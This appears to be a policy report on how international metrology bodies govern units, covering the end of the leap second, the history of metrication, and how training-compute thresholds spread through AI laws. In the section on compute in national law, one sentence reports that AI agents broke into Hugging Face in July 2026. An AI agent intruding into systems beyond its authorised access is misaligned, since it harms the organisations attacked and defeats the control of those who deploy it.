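The International Committee (CIPM) has eighteen members, all from different countries, and most have held senior posts in national measurement institutes. Ten consultative committees, each covering a field such as mass, time or electricity, send it technical proposals. The CIPM turns these into draft resolutions. Governments vote on them at the General Conference (CGPM), which now usually meets every four years and must meet at least every six. The International Bureau (BIPM) carries out the decisions. It also calculates the world's official time and runs comparisons between national laboratories.

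CIPM's *Convocation of the 28th meeting of the General Conference* (2026) went to embassies on 13 January with a list of seven draft resolutions for the October 2026 meeting. Governments had until 31 May to send their own proposals.

The CGPM exists only while it is in session, so governments control the organisation directly for about three days every four years. CIPM's *Session II of the 114th meeting* (2025) records a debate about whether a standing commission of eleven delegates should speak for governments between sessions. Most CIPM members disliked the idea, and several pointed out that the treaty already gave the CIPM that job. The committee agreed to consult governments on a commission that would deal only with elections to the CIPM.

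Each state has one vote at the CGPM. A technical resolution can pass despite objections, although the BIPM's director told the CIPM in 2025 that a strong consensus was highly desirable. But under the regulations attached to the treaty, a single state can block an increase in the states' total contributions by opposing it. Before the 2026 conference, the CIPM discussed whether to allow online voting. Its Swiss vice-president, Philippe Richard, suggested that delegates would find it harder to vote against the budget if they were in the room. The CIPM (2026) then decided that all voting would be in person.

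The BIPM divides the total among its members according to the United Nations scale, which reflects ability to pay, with a minimum and a maximum share. The total for 2026 is about 13.6 million euros, an average of roughly 200,000 per member, and it supports a staff of about 70. For 2028 to 2031 the CIPM planned to ask for increases of 1.5% a year, less than the 2% inflation it expected. Even that worried some members, because many national institutes were cutting staff, according to CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026). One member warned against linking the increase to particular new activities, since a state that disliked one of them might vote against the whole budget. The same risk would arise if an increase were linked to measuring AI training compute.

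### How the scope grew after 1921

In 1921 governments extended the treaty beyond length and mass by changing two of its articles and some of the attached regulations. The changes allowed the Bureau to keep electrical standards once the CIPM had coordinated the work on them and the CGPM had agreed unanimously. They also had the Bureau determine physical constants where better values would make measurements more precise, and coordinate similar work elsewhere. They enlarged the CIPM from fourteen members to its present eighteen.

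Governments had to ratify this amendment, but they didn't have to found a second organisation or argue again about votes and premises. They haven't amended the treaty since. The Bureau took on electricity in 1927, photometry (the measurement of light) in 1937, ionising radiation in 1960, time scales in 1988 and chemistry in 2000.

The treaty's 1921 wording doesn't obviously apply to chemistry, which the Bureau works on, or to operations inside a computer. In practice the treaty seems to cover whatever its members will let the Bureau work on. Money is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to work on compute than the legal basis.

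The organisation also does not take every change to governments. The CGPM adopts a short definition of each unit, and the consultative committees maintain a longer document on how to apply it, called a *mise en pratique*, which they can update without a government vote. In April 2025, for example, the chemistry committee agreed an update to the document for the mole, which included improvements to a method based on electrolysis.

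A compute standard could work the same way. Governments might adopt the principle that a model's total includes all the operations that contributed to its capabilities, and leave experts to decide what this means for synthetic data or merged models. However, those details can determine whether a law applies to a company, whereas a better way to realise the mole gave nobody new legal duties. Governments may therefore be less willing to leave them to experts.

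### Ending the leap second

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the basis of civil time in most countries. It runs at the rate of atomic clocks, which are steadier than the Earth's rotation. Since 1972, timekeepers have kept UTC within 0.9 seconds of time measured by the Earth's rotation by occasionally adding a leap second, which makes one minute 61 seconds long. They have added 27, most recently at the end of 2016, according to the University of Cambridge.

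Software often handles a 61-second minute badly. In 2012, a leap second crashed Reddit and other websites and disrupted an Australian airline's booking system, stranding passengers (许, 2026, *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*).

The dispute over whether to stop adding leap seconds began in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that regulates radio. The ITU had a say because radio stations broadcast the time. Its radio section had been proposing an end to leap seconds since 1999, according to Scientific American's *Leap Seconds May Hit a Speed Bump*. In 2012 the ITU's member governments disagreed, with the United States, France and Japan among those in favour and Britain, Canada and China among those against, and they postponed the decision. In 2015 they postponed it again and asked for a report by 2023.

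Supporters of the leap second had a reasonable case. American Scientist's *Time to Save the Leap Second* argued that many religions and cultures require time tied to the sun, and that anyone who wanted a time scale without leap seconds could already use International Atomic Time. Judah Levine, a physicist who designed the American version of UTC, told National Geographic that there was "no obvious best solution". If there had been, he said, timekeepers would have adopted it years earlier.

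In 2015 the ITU in effect left the decision on leap seconds to the CGPM but kept control of how stations distribute UTC, Scientific American explains. In 2022 the CGPM resolved to stop adding leap seconds by 2035, ScienceAlert reported. Russia voted against, mainly because it wanted until 2040 to adapt its GLONASS navigation satellites, which use leap seconds. The resolution did not set an exact date or a new limit on how far UTC can drift from time based on the Earth's rotation. The ITU could still have obstructed the change, but in 2023 its conference endorsed it and gave radio stations until 2040 to update their signals.

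By then the Earth had been rotating unusually fast for several years. If this continued, timekeepers would have to remove a second for the first time, possibly around 2029. Experts put the chance of this "negative leap second" happening by 2035 at 30%, according to 许. Industrial groups tested commercial equipment and found that most of it couldn't handle a negative leap second correctly.

In June 2025 Noël Dimarcq, the president of the consultative committee on time, told the CIPM that industry wanted an early date and might bypass UTC as the world's reference if there was any delay. Martin Milton, the BIPM's director at the time, said that if the Bureau removed a second, many users would look for another timing system and national institutes would lose their role in providing the world's time.

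Some users had already stopped following UTC exactly. The American GPS satellites keep their own time without leap seconds, and IFLScience reports that the 2022 decision was partly meant to bring such systems back to UTC. Google has spread a leap second over 24 hours, which puts its clocks up to half a second off UTC during that day. Other companies have spread it over different periods, so their clocks briefly differed from Google's as well as from UTC.

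Dimarcq's committee considered new limits of 100 seconds, which it expected to last about a century, and one hour, which it expected to last about a thousand years. It chose the hour, which it said caused no problem for most countries. In early 2026 the CIPM agreed by correspondence to propose 20 May 2027 as the starting date, and on 15 October the CGPM adopted the resolution, as Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026) reported.

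| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals to decision in principle | 1999–2022 | 23 years |
| Decision in principle to limit and date | 2022–2026 | 4 years |
| Limit and date to start | October 2026–May 2027 | 7 months |

The prospect of a negative leap second gave governments a likely date for the damage and a test any manufacturer could run. Before that, each government could reasonably prefer its own arrangements and ask for another study. The long delay was also partly due to the ITU, where the time scale was a small item on the agenda of a conference about radio frequencies. The CGPM had fewer other items to discuss, and its delegates came largely from institutes that produced the time scale.

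Governments face no deadline like the negative leap second for agreeing on a rule for counting compute. If they do nothing for five years, no equipment will fail on a known day, and companies have no official international rule to abandon. The more likely danger is that companies and regulators get used to the rules they already have, such as the European Commission's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum's principles. An international body that started later would then have to persuade people to give up figures they had been reporting for years, much as Giovanni Giorgi had to persuade physicists to change units after 1901.

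### The new second can wait

The CGPM is also preparing to redefine the second, and this has gone much more slowly. Since 1967 the second has been the time taken by 9,192,631,770 oscillations of the radiation that caesium atoms absorb or emit when they move between two particular energy levels. Newer clocks use visible light, which oscillates tens of thousands of times faster, and the best of them are about a hundred times more accurate than the best caesium clocks.

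Metrologists have not agreed on which atoms to use in redefining the second. They could choose a single transition in one kind of atom, as in the present definition, or a combination of several transitions. A combination would make the definition less dependent on a single choice but harder to explain and put into practice. In June 2025 the shortlist had two or three single transitions and one combination, and Dimarcq doubted that the combination would be ready before 2030.

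In 2016 the consultative committee on time drew up its first roadmap for redefining the second. It hopes for a decision in 2030, fourteen years later, if specialists agree on an option and the clocks meet a list of conditions. If this doesn't happen by the 2030 conference, the decision may have to wait for the next one, in about 2034.

When the CIPM asked what users wanted, Dimarcq replied that they had no urgent need for a new definition of the second, though they did urgently need the leap second to end. The caesium definition is good enough for nearly everyone, so choosing a replacement hastily would do more harm than choosing one late.

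The same committee prepared the end of the leap second and the redefinition of the second for the same conference, so procedure can't explain the difference in speed. The difference is partly due to demand and partly technical. Ending the leap second required only a number and a date, while redefining the second requires laboratories around the world to build better clocks and show that the clocks agree. A rule for counting training compute is closer to ending the leap second, because experts could write one now, and the arguments would be over which operations to include.

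### Who could look after a counting rule

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly take on the work, but none is known to be writing a rule for counting training compute.

| Organisation | Mandate | Members | Usual time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Bureau, with the CIPM and CGPM | Worldwide agreement on measurement | States that have joined the Metre Convention | Government decisions every four years or so |
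| ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI | International standards for AI | National standards bodies | About three years |
| European standards committee on AI | Standards to support the AI Act | National standards bodies of 34 countries | About three years |
| National measurement institutes | Measurement standards for one country | None (mostly public bodies) | Up to about two years for guidance |

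The BIPM has said a fair amount about AI, nearly all of it about data and trust. *Metrology in the Digital Age* predicts that measurement science will be essential to international protocols for AI, but its practical examples are machine-readable data and digital calibration certificates. *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* describes an earlier workshop where a French speaker discussed bias, uncertainty and the certification of AI models, and a German speaker discussed reference data. By March 2026 a task group on safe and trustworthy AI had drafted a survey of the world's AI regulations, and another workshop had looked at how to use measurement science to assess AI systems. The CIPM also submitted a resolution encouraging work on "digital metrology for AI and complex systems" to the October conference. That wording could cover training compute, though there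 is no sign that its drafters were thinking of it.

The Bureau has few people to spare for such work. In March 2026 its digital team consisted of a new liaison officer and the coordinator of its comparisons database, and the Bureau was recruiting a software developer. The director told the CIPM that doing more digital work might mean doing less of something else.

Lunar time shows how the Bureau acquires a new task. Space agencies planning missions to the Moon needed a common time there and asked the Bureau and the time committee for help. The committee began work on a draft resolution in September 2025, and the CIPM published it in January 2026. The draft didn't choose between a time scale for the Moon's surface and one for its centre, because the agencies and the committee hadn't agreed. The Bureau's plans for 2028 to 2031 include only a feasibility study, because the Bureau would need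 more money to do the actual work. AI regulators could make a similar request, and would probably get an answer sooner if they offered to pay.

One advantage of the Bureau is that it already brings together the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most. The CIPM has an American vice-president and a Chinese member. Annette Koo, the director since the start of 2026, told the CIPM that one of several reasons for doing some work at the Bureau was that all member states could keep their access whatever happened in geopolitics. That would be useful for comparing how American and Chinese auditors count the same training run.

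The rule is a written specification, a *norme* rather than an *étalon*, and ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) routinely write such documents. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, has worked on standards since 2017. Countries, including the United States and China, take part through their national standards bodies. A draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it, so no single country has a veto.

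SC 42's recent work on measurement is about testing. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports that two standards on testing AI systems have reached the publication stage and cite its benchmarks as examples. It is also helping with a standard on what makes a good benchmark and with guidance on managing AI systems. A rule for counting training compute would be simpler than most of these documents.

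The main worry is who would write the standard. MLCommons encourages people to join by noting that "standards are made by those in the room", and many people on technical committees work for companies with a stake in the result. Engineers from AI developers know most about how training works, but their employers gain from a rule that leaves operations out of the count. Makers of speed meters also take part in standards work, but they don't pay drivers' fines. SC 42 would need regulators and independent researchers involved from the first draft, and they may struggle to find the time and travel money.

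The European committee, JTC 21, belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards on topics such as risk management, data quality and human oversight by April 2025, a deadline they missed. The request concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, whereas the compute thresholds apply to general-purpose models. The Commission would probably have to make a new request before JTC 21 took up training compute.

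The Commission has a quicker option. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, it can itself adopt a binding rule, called a delegated act, that sets out how to measure and calculate the figures developers must document, including training compute. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission could use this power to turn its guidelines into law without waiting for a standards body. The rule would bind every developer that sells general-purpose models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, but governments outside the EU would have no say in it.

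National measurement institutes can publish guidance without other countries' agreement. NIST published its framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, two years after Congress called for one. The institutes are also well placed to test a draft rule, because they are used to comparing their results and explaining the differences.

A few of them could start together. In June 2025 the G7 governments backed NMI-Q, a group in which national institutes from "like-minded" countries collaborate on quantum technology. When the CIPM discussed a quantum group of its own later that month, several members had serious reservations about any reference to NMI-Q, which the CIPM doesn't oversee, and the committee agreed not to mention it. A group like NMI-Q for training compute could probably produce a rule within two years. But if the group excluded China, the Chinese government would be as reluctant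 to accept its rule as the US government would be to accept a Chinese one.

The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. A few national institutes, preferably including the Chinese one, could test a draft on open models while SC 42 turned it into an international standard, and the CIPM could then ask governments to endorse it. The next conference is likely to be in 2030, and the CIPM will probably want draft resolutions ready by January of that year. SC 42 usually takes three years to produce a standard, so work would have to start almost immediately.

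## From international agreement to national law and everyday use

Shopkeepers and companies have to follow a standard endorsed by the General Conference only once a national law requires it, and people may ignore that law for decades. Countries decided separately whether to join the Metre Convention and whether to use the metre, and they made those decisions in either order.

Regulations attached to the treaty, which the U.S. Metric Association reproduces in English, required the Conference to "discuss and initiate measures necessary for the dissemination" of the metric system. But the Conference could not make a member adopt it.

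| Country | First metric law | Joined the treaty | Compulsory in trade | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1795 | 1875 | 1840 | Old local measures in some villages, until late in the century |
| Germany | 1868 | 1875 | 1872 | The *Pfund*, as a name for 500 grams |
| Britain | 1864 (optional) | 1884 | 2000, with exceptions | Miles, and pints of beer |
| United States | 1866 (optional) | 1875 | Never | Feet, pounds and gallons |
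| India | 1956 | 1957 | 1962 | Some traditional units for land and gold |

France was the first country to adopt the metre, but took decades to bring it into everyday use. The law of 7 April 1795 created the metre, the gram and the litre, and most people kept using the old units. In 1812 Napoleon's government let retailers use compromise units with old names and rounded metric values. A *livre* was now 500 grams, divided into 16 ounces, and a *toise* was two metres. Customers could halve and quarter these units, as they always had. Schools and government offices kept the decimal system, however, and a law of 1837 made it compulsory for everyone from the start of 1840. Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) describes old measures still in use in country districts decades later.

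Germany made metric units compulsory only four years after passing its metric law, partly because many Germans were already buying food in half-kilograms. Prussia and other German states had adopted the customs union's pound of exactly 500 grams in the 1850s. The North German Confederation passed the metric law in 1868, allowed the new units from 1870 and required them from 1872, by which time the new German Empire had taken over the law.

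Britain took 136 years to get from allowing contracts in metric units to selling loose goods in them. Parliament allowed the contracts in 1864, and a bill to make the system compulsory failed by five votes in 1871. Britain joined the Metre Convention in 1884, but this did not change the units used in shops. The government backed a changeover in 1965 and hoped to finish it in ten years. Packaged goods switched in 1995 and loose goods, such as fruit and vegetables, in 2000, after European directives required it.

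Congress made metric units legal in the United States in 1866. In 1893 Thomas Mendenhall, who ran the federal weights and measures office, began to define the yard and the pound from the new metric standards, and set the yard at 3600/3937 of a metre. The treaty mattered here because it had given the country a metre bar that was better than any of its yard standards. American carpenters kept using feet, which were now defined as fractions of a metre. A 1975 law called for voluntary conversion and created a board to coordinate it. The board could not compel anyone to convert, and the Reagan administration closed it in 1982.

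After independence, India went from national law to everyday use in about six years. Its parliament passed a weights and measures act in 1956, and the country joined the Metre Convention in 1957 (Gupta 2009, *Metre Convention and Evolution of Base Units*). The government also introduced a decimal currency in 1957 and phased in the metric units by trade and region until 1962. The colonial authorities had passed a law in 1871 for a unit of weight equal to the kilogram but never put it into effect.

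### What made whole populations change

Several of the countries that signed in 1875 had not yet made the metric system compulsory, so they are a fair test of the treaty's own effect. Norway made it compulsory in 1882, Sweden in 1889 and Denmark in 1912. Russia completed its change in 1927, after a revolution, and Turkey in the early 1930s, after a republic had replaced the Ottoman Empire, which had signed the treaty. The United States still hasn't made it compulsory. If joining the treaty had led governments to require the metric system, these dates would be much closer together.

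Historians of measurement mostly look for political causes. Witold Kula argued in *Measures and Men* (1970) that the old measures were part of the feudal order. A lord who controlled the local bushel could collect more grain for the same nominal rent by using a bigger bushel or heaping it higher. Many of the petitions that French communities drew up in 1789 asked for a single measure for this reason. Reformers had wanted uniform measures long before, but no king had managed to strip the nobility of the right to set them. The revolutionaries abolished feudal privileges in August 1789, which made a national standard possible.

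The French peasants who wanted a single system of measures had not asked for decimal units with Greek names. Ken Alder, in *The Measure of All Things* (2002), repeats a contemporary estimate that France had about 250,000 different local units under some 800 names. People were attached to these units, he explains, because they conveyed useful information. A village might measure a field by the days needed to plough it or the seed needed to sow it. A buyer learned more from such a figure than from the area, because it also depended on the soil. Tax officials and merchants from elsewhere gained most from uniform units, which helps explain why the change needed a government strong enough to enforce it.

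New states often had both the power and the motive to adopt the metric system. Italy and Germany needed common measures to unite territories that had each used their own, and the republics of Latin America wanted to replace Spanish and Portuguese units. Empires spread the system too. France made it compulsory in Algeria in the 1840s, while most of Britain's colonies, including India, converted only after independence. Compulsory schooling then gradually brought the system into everyday use, because children learned the metre before they got used to other units.

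This explanation doesn't cover Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which converted through ordinary legislation, without a revolution or a conquest. They probably did so because so many of their neighbours and customers had already changed. Although these were small countries with good schools and capable governments, the change took up to 37 years.

### Why British and American industry held out

Engineers were among the fiercest opponents in both countries. They could do the conversions better than anyone, but they worried about their tools. A lathe cuts a screw thread by turning the metal while a long master screw moves the cutting tool along it, and gears set the ratio between the two movements. If the master screw is in inches, cutting an exact millimetre thread requires a gear with 127 teeth, because an inch is 127/5 millimetres. A workshop that switched to metric would also need new drills,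 taps and gauges, and would have to keep the old ones for decades to repair machines it had already sold.

Philadelphia engineers estimated in the 1870s that re-equipping a machine shop with 250 workers for metric work would cost at least $150,000, or $600 a worker, not far short of a machinist's yearly pay. Manufacturers had an interest in a high estimate, and this one assumed that a shop would replace its equipment all at once. General Motors converted gradually from the 1970s, as it introduced new models, and spent far less than it had expected.

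In Britain the textile trade had similar objections. Cotton spinners graded yarn by the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound, so a pound of "60s" yarn contained 60 hanks. Measured in kilometres per kilogram, the same yarn would be about 102. Every price list, wage agreement and machine setting that used the old numbers would need converting, with no improvement in the yarn. The House of Commons rejected another compulsory metric bill in 1907, by 150 votes to 118.

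Both countries also had large markets that shared their units, Britain in its empire and the United States at home. But a growing share of British exports went to metric countries, and in 1965 Britain's main industrial federation asked the government for a switch to metric units, which manufacturers had fought sixty years earlier. American firms had less reason to ask, because many of those that sold abroad converted on their own and the rest could ignore the matter.

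### Training compute in national law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, was the first legal use of a total operation count for AI. Export controls had long used computing speeds, but the order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later.

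| Rule | Threshold (total operations) | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | In force August 2024 | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | July 2025 | In use, but not binding |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
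| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025 | Enacted, applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | 10^26 | January 2026 | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Law similar to California's | Signed July 2026 | Enacted |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of these laws, gives most of the American and European thresholds. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the start date for California, and WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports the Illinois signing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that had enacted such laws by October.

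A Massachusetts bill uses California's criteria, according to CSIS. In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by the AI company Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

A compute threshold has different legal force in different places. In the EU, training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's legislature considered and dropped a weaker power, which would have let the attorney general only propose extending the law to smaller developers. Coverage in California therefore depends more on the compute threshold alone, although the heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have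 annual revenue above $500 million.

The compute figure also doesn't show how much a law requires of the developers it covers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

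Outside Europe, the United States and South Korea, governments have mostly regulated AI without compute thresholds. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public regardless of the compute used to build them. Japan's 2025 AI law has neither a compute threshold nor penalties. Britain has no statutory threshold, although *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes Britain's emerging voluntary code as using comparable benchmarks.

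India has no compute threshold either, and may see little need for one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists five competing definitions of "frontier AI", one of which is a compute threshold. It recommends that India use the smallest model that can do each job. If India followed this advice, it would have few training runs near 10^25 operations, so it would mainly be interested in the count for models that foreigners had trained.

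### How quickly the operation count spread

The AI Act entered into force nine months after the American order. By the end of January 2026, two years and three months after the order, thresholds expressed in operations were in force in the European Union, California and South Korea. The metre spread much more slowly. After France, the first country to make it compulsory by its own choice was the Netherlands, in 1820, 25 years after the French law.

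The count of training compute spread without a treaty or an international organisation. CSIS attributes the similarity of the American and European rules mainly to people who worked on several of them. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of California's report on frontier AI, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the EU's code of practice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and then chaired another of those groups. The same few companies commented on every draft. This resembles the geodesists' network of the 1860s, except that these people could put their number directly into law.

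The 10^26 threshold came from the American order. The order remained the reference point for most state bills after it was revoked in 2025, and CSIS says that it was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who chose a threshold ten times lower. California used 10^26 despite the revocation, much as other countries adopted the metre despite France's retreat from it in 1812. In both cases, other governments had a use for the standard that didn't depend on support from the government that introduced it.

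New York's RAISE Act shows how copying can produce agreement. An earlier version also required that a model's training had cost at least $100 million, and had a separate test for models made by distillation. The accounting firm KPMG explains that the governor then negotiated changes to align the act with California's SB 53, and legislators introduced those changes in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the two laws now have the same compute benchmark and revenue threshold. New York adds only a few qualifications, such as an exemption for universities doing academic research.

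Some legislators have preferred to set thresholds in dollars. A Michigan bill would cover models whose computing cost more than $5 million, if their developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. The $5 million threshold seems designed to cover DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. Dollars are more familiar than operations, but the same training run costs less as chips get cheaper, and a company that owns its chips has to decide how much of their cost to assign to each run.

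### One unit, different totals

The claim that the unit has spread without a treaty is largely right, though it has spread only among regulators interested in the most expensive models, not to everyone. Even these regulators don't define it quite uniformly. The American order referred to "integer or floating-point operations", and so does California's law, according to the National Law Review. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Integers are whole numbers, which chips can also multiply and add. If a developer found a way to train a large model entirely with integers, the model's total could exceed 10^26 operations under California's law and be zero on a literal reading of the AI Act. Nearly all training uses floating-point numbers today, so this gap is easy to close before it matters.

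People can also be familiar with the term without understanding it. A CSIS comparison written for policymakers defines FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second" but then uses the word correctly for totals. If a legislator copied that definition into a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, even the largest data centres would fall far below it, because they run at around 10^20 operations per second, a millionth of the threshold.

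The rules for counting compute differ more. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. This names reinforcement learning explicitly, while the European guidelines cover it only under a general principle. But it doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the guidelines count unless the data are public.

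Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the first stage of training, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating data that it doesn't release. Its total under the European guidelines is 1.1 × 10^26. In California the total is 9 × 10^25 if generating the data doesn't count as training, which would put the model just below the law's threshold. The state could argue that it does count, and the developer would have no settled rule to consult. The developer would also have to calculate two totals for the same model.

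The discrepancy is larger for companies that modify someone else's model. If the original took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a second company adds 10^24, the European guidelines give the second company no new duties as a model developer, because it used far less than a third of the original amount. California's definition adds the compute used for later changes to that of the original run. Read literally, it could make the second company the developer of a model trained with 1.51 × 10^26 operations, even though the company performed less than 1% of them. The legislature probably didn't intend this.

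Governments have settled on only three threshold values, two of them in the EU. CSIS found more agreement on what developers above the thresholds should do. Nearly every law or code it compared requires these developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. Some governments have therefore copied one another's requirements before agreeing on how to measure which companies must meet them.

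An international counting rule could enter California law through the advice that the state's Department of Technology must give the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists "widely accepted national and international standards" among the things those definitions should reflect, and sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the first report. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test could be simpler, and whether outsiders could verify the answer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

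An international standard that met those criteria would therefore be considered in Sacramento within about a year of publication. The legislature would still have to change the law, and New York would then have to copy the change or the two states' laws would diverge. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to put the Californian law into practice, that the law has already inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. If California wrote a detailed counting rule first, that rule might well become the American standard, and an international committee would have to start from it.

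### How many people have to change

Metrication required almost everyone to change something. Germany had about 41 million people when its law took effect, and India had about 440 million in 1961. Households had to change their habits, and shops had to replace their scales or weights. Governments had to print conversion tables, retrain inspectors and wait for a generation to go through school.

By comparison, very few developers have to calculate training compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI's database listed three models above 10^26 operations, from two companies, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The true numbers are probably higher, since most leading developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to make a good estimate. Still, the total of about eighteen was within the ten to twenty models that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should capture. The think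 tank Brookings says California's law applies to "only a handful of actors". A dozen developers might account for nearly all the training runs relevant to these laws.

Changing is also easy for AI developers. A developer that adopts a new counting rule has to alter a calculation and perhaps keep better records, whereas the Philadelphia machine shops would have had to replace their tools. The developer can also keep reporting under an old rule with little extra work. So the last stage of acceptance, use by the people who measure, could follow a legal requirement within months, although it took decades in France.

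But a small group can resist more effectively. A French grocer who kept his old weights had no influence on the law, whereas an AI company can send lawyers and engineers to comment on every draft. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed and that those closer to existing industry practice became law. SB 1047, for example, would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as on developers. California's governor vetoed it in 2024, arguing in part that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

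The manufacturers objected only to the cost of changing units, but AI companies near a threshold also care what their measured total is. Brookings reports a concern that developers will stay just under 10^26 operations to avoid the law. A new counting rule could put some of them over that threshold, and they would oppose it even if following it cost nothing.

The number of companies covered may also grow beyond a dozen. The investor David Sacks objected to the draft federal bill because he thought a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B allow a rough estimate of what a run of that size would cost. By the short formula, each chip performed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations would take about 8 million chip hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $16 million, which a well-funded start-up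 can already afford. A run of 10^26 would cost about $160 million. Both figures leave out staff and failed experiments, and both will fall as chips improve. If the threshold stayed fixed, the rule would gradually reach companies without the staff to argue about synthetic data, and they would need a much simpler version of it.

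## Whether compute still tracks what AI can do, and the case for agreed evaluations

A metre of cloth was as long in 1954 as in 1875, but each year developers can train a better model with the same 10^25 operations. A compute threshold can therefore become a much poorer guide to what a model can do while governments are still negotiating it.

### How fast compute and efficiency grow

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates the growth in training compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about ten times as much compute, but this is only an extrapolation.

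Efficiency is harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 2.7 a year, but the factor could be from 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the efficiency of running finished models improved at a similar rate, about threefold a year.

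There may not be a single rate. The trend that Ho and colleagues measured implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period to measure each one's contribution. Even after adding estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more in larger training runs.

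*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues also came from MIRI, and fast progress in efficiency strengthens the case for that proposal's low threshold. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute.

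The objection seems sound. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, did at least as well on most common tests and took less than a tenth of the compute. That one pair of models would imply a gain of about 350-fold a year. Still, the high estimates may be the relevant ones for a regulator who wants to know how soon someone else could catch up with a particular model using much less compute.

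### Six years of doublings

The General Conference (CGPM) took six years to get from ordering its enquiry in 1948 to adopting the base units. Suppose an agreement on a compute threshold took as long. If training compute doubles every six months, that period contains 12 doublings:

2^12 = 4,096

If negotiators started with a threshold equal to the world's largest training run, the largest run would be about 4,000 times the threshold by the time they finished. At Epoch AI's central estimate, it would be nearly 16,000 times the threshold.

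At the rate Ho and colleagues found, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 380 over the same six years. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the start of the talks would take about 2.6 × 10^22 at the end, which is below even the European Commission's lower threshold of 10^23. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the factor that runs from 33 to 65,000.

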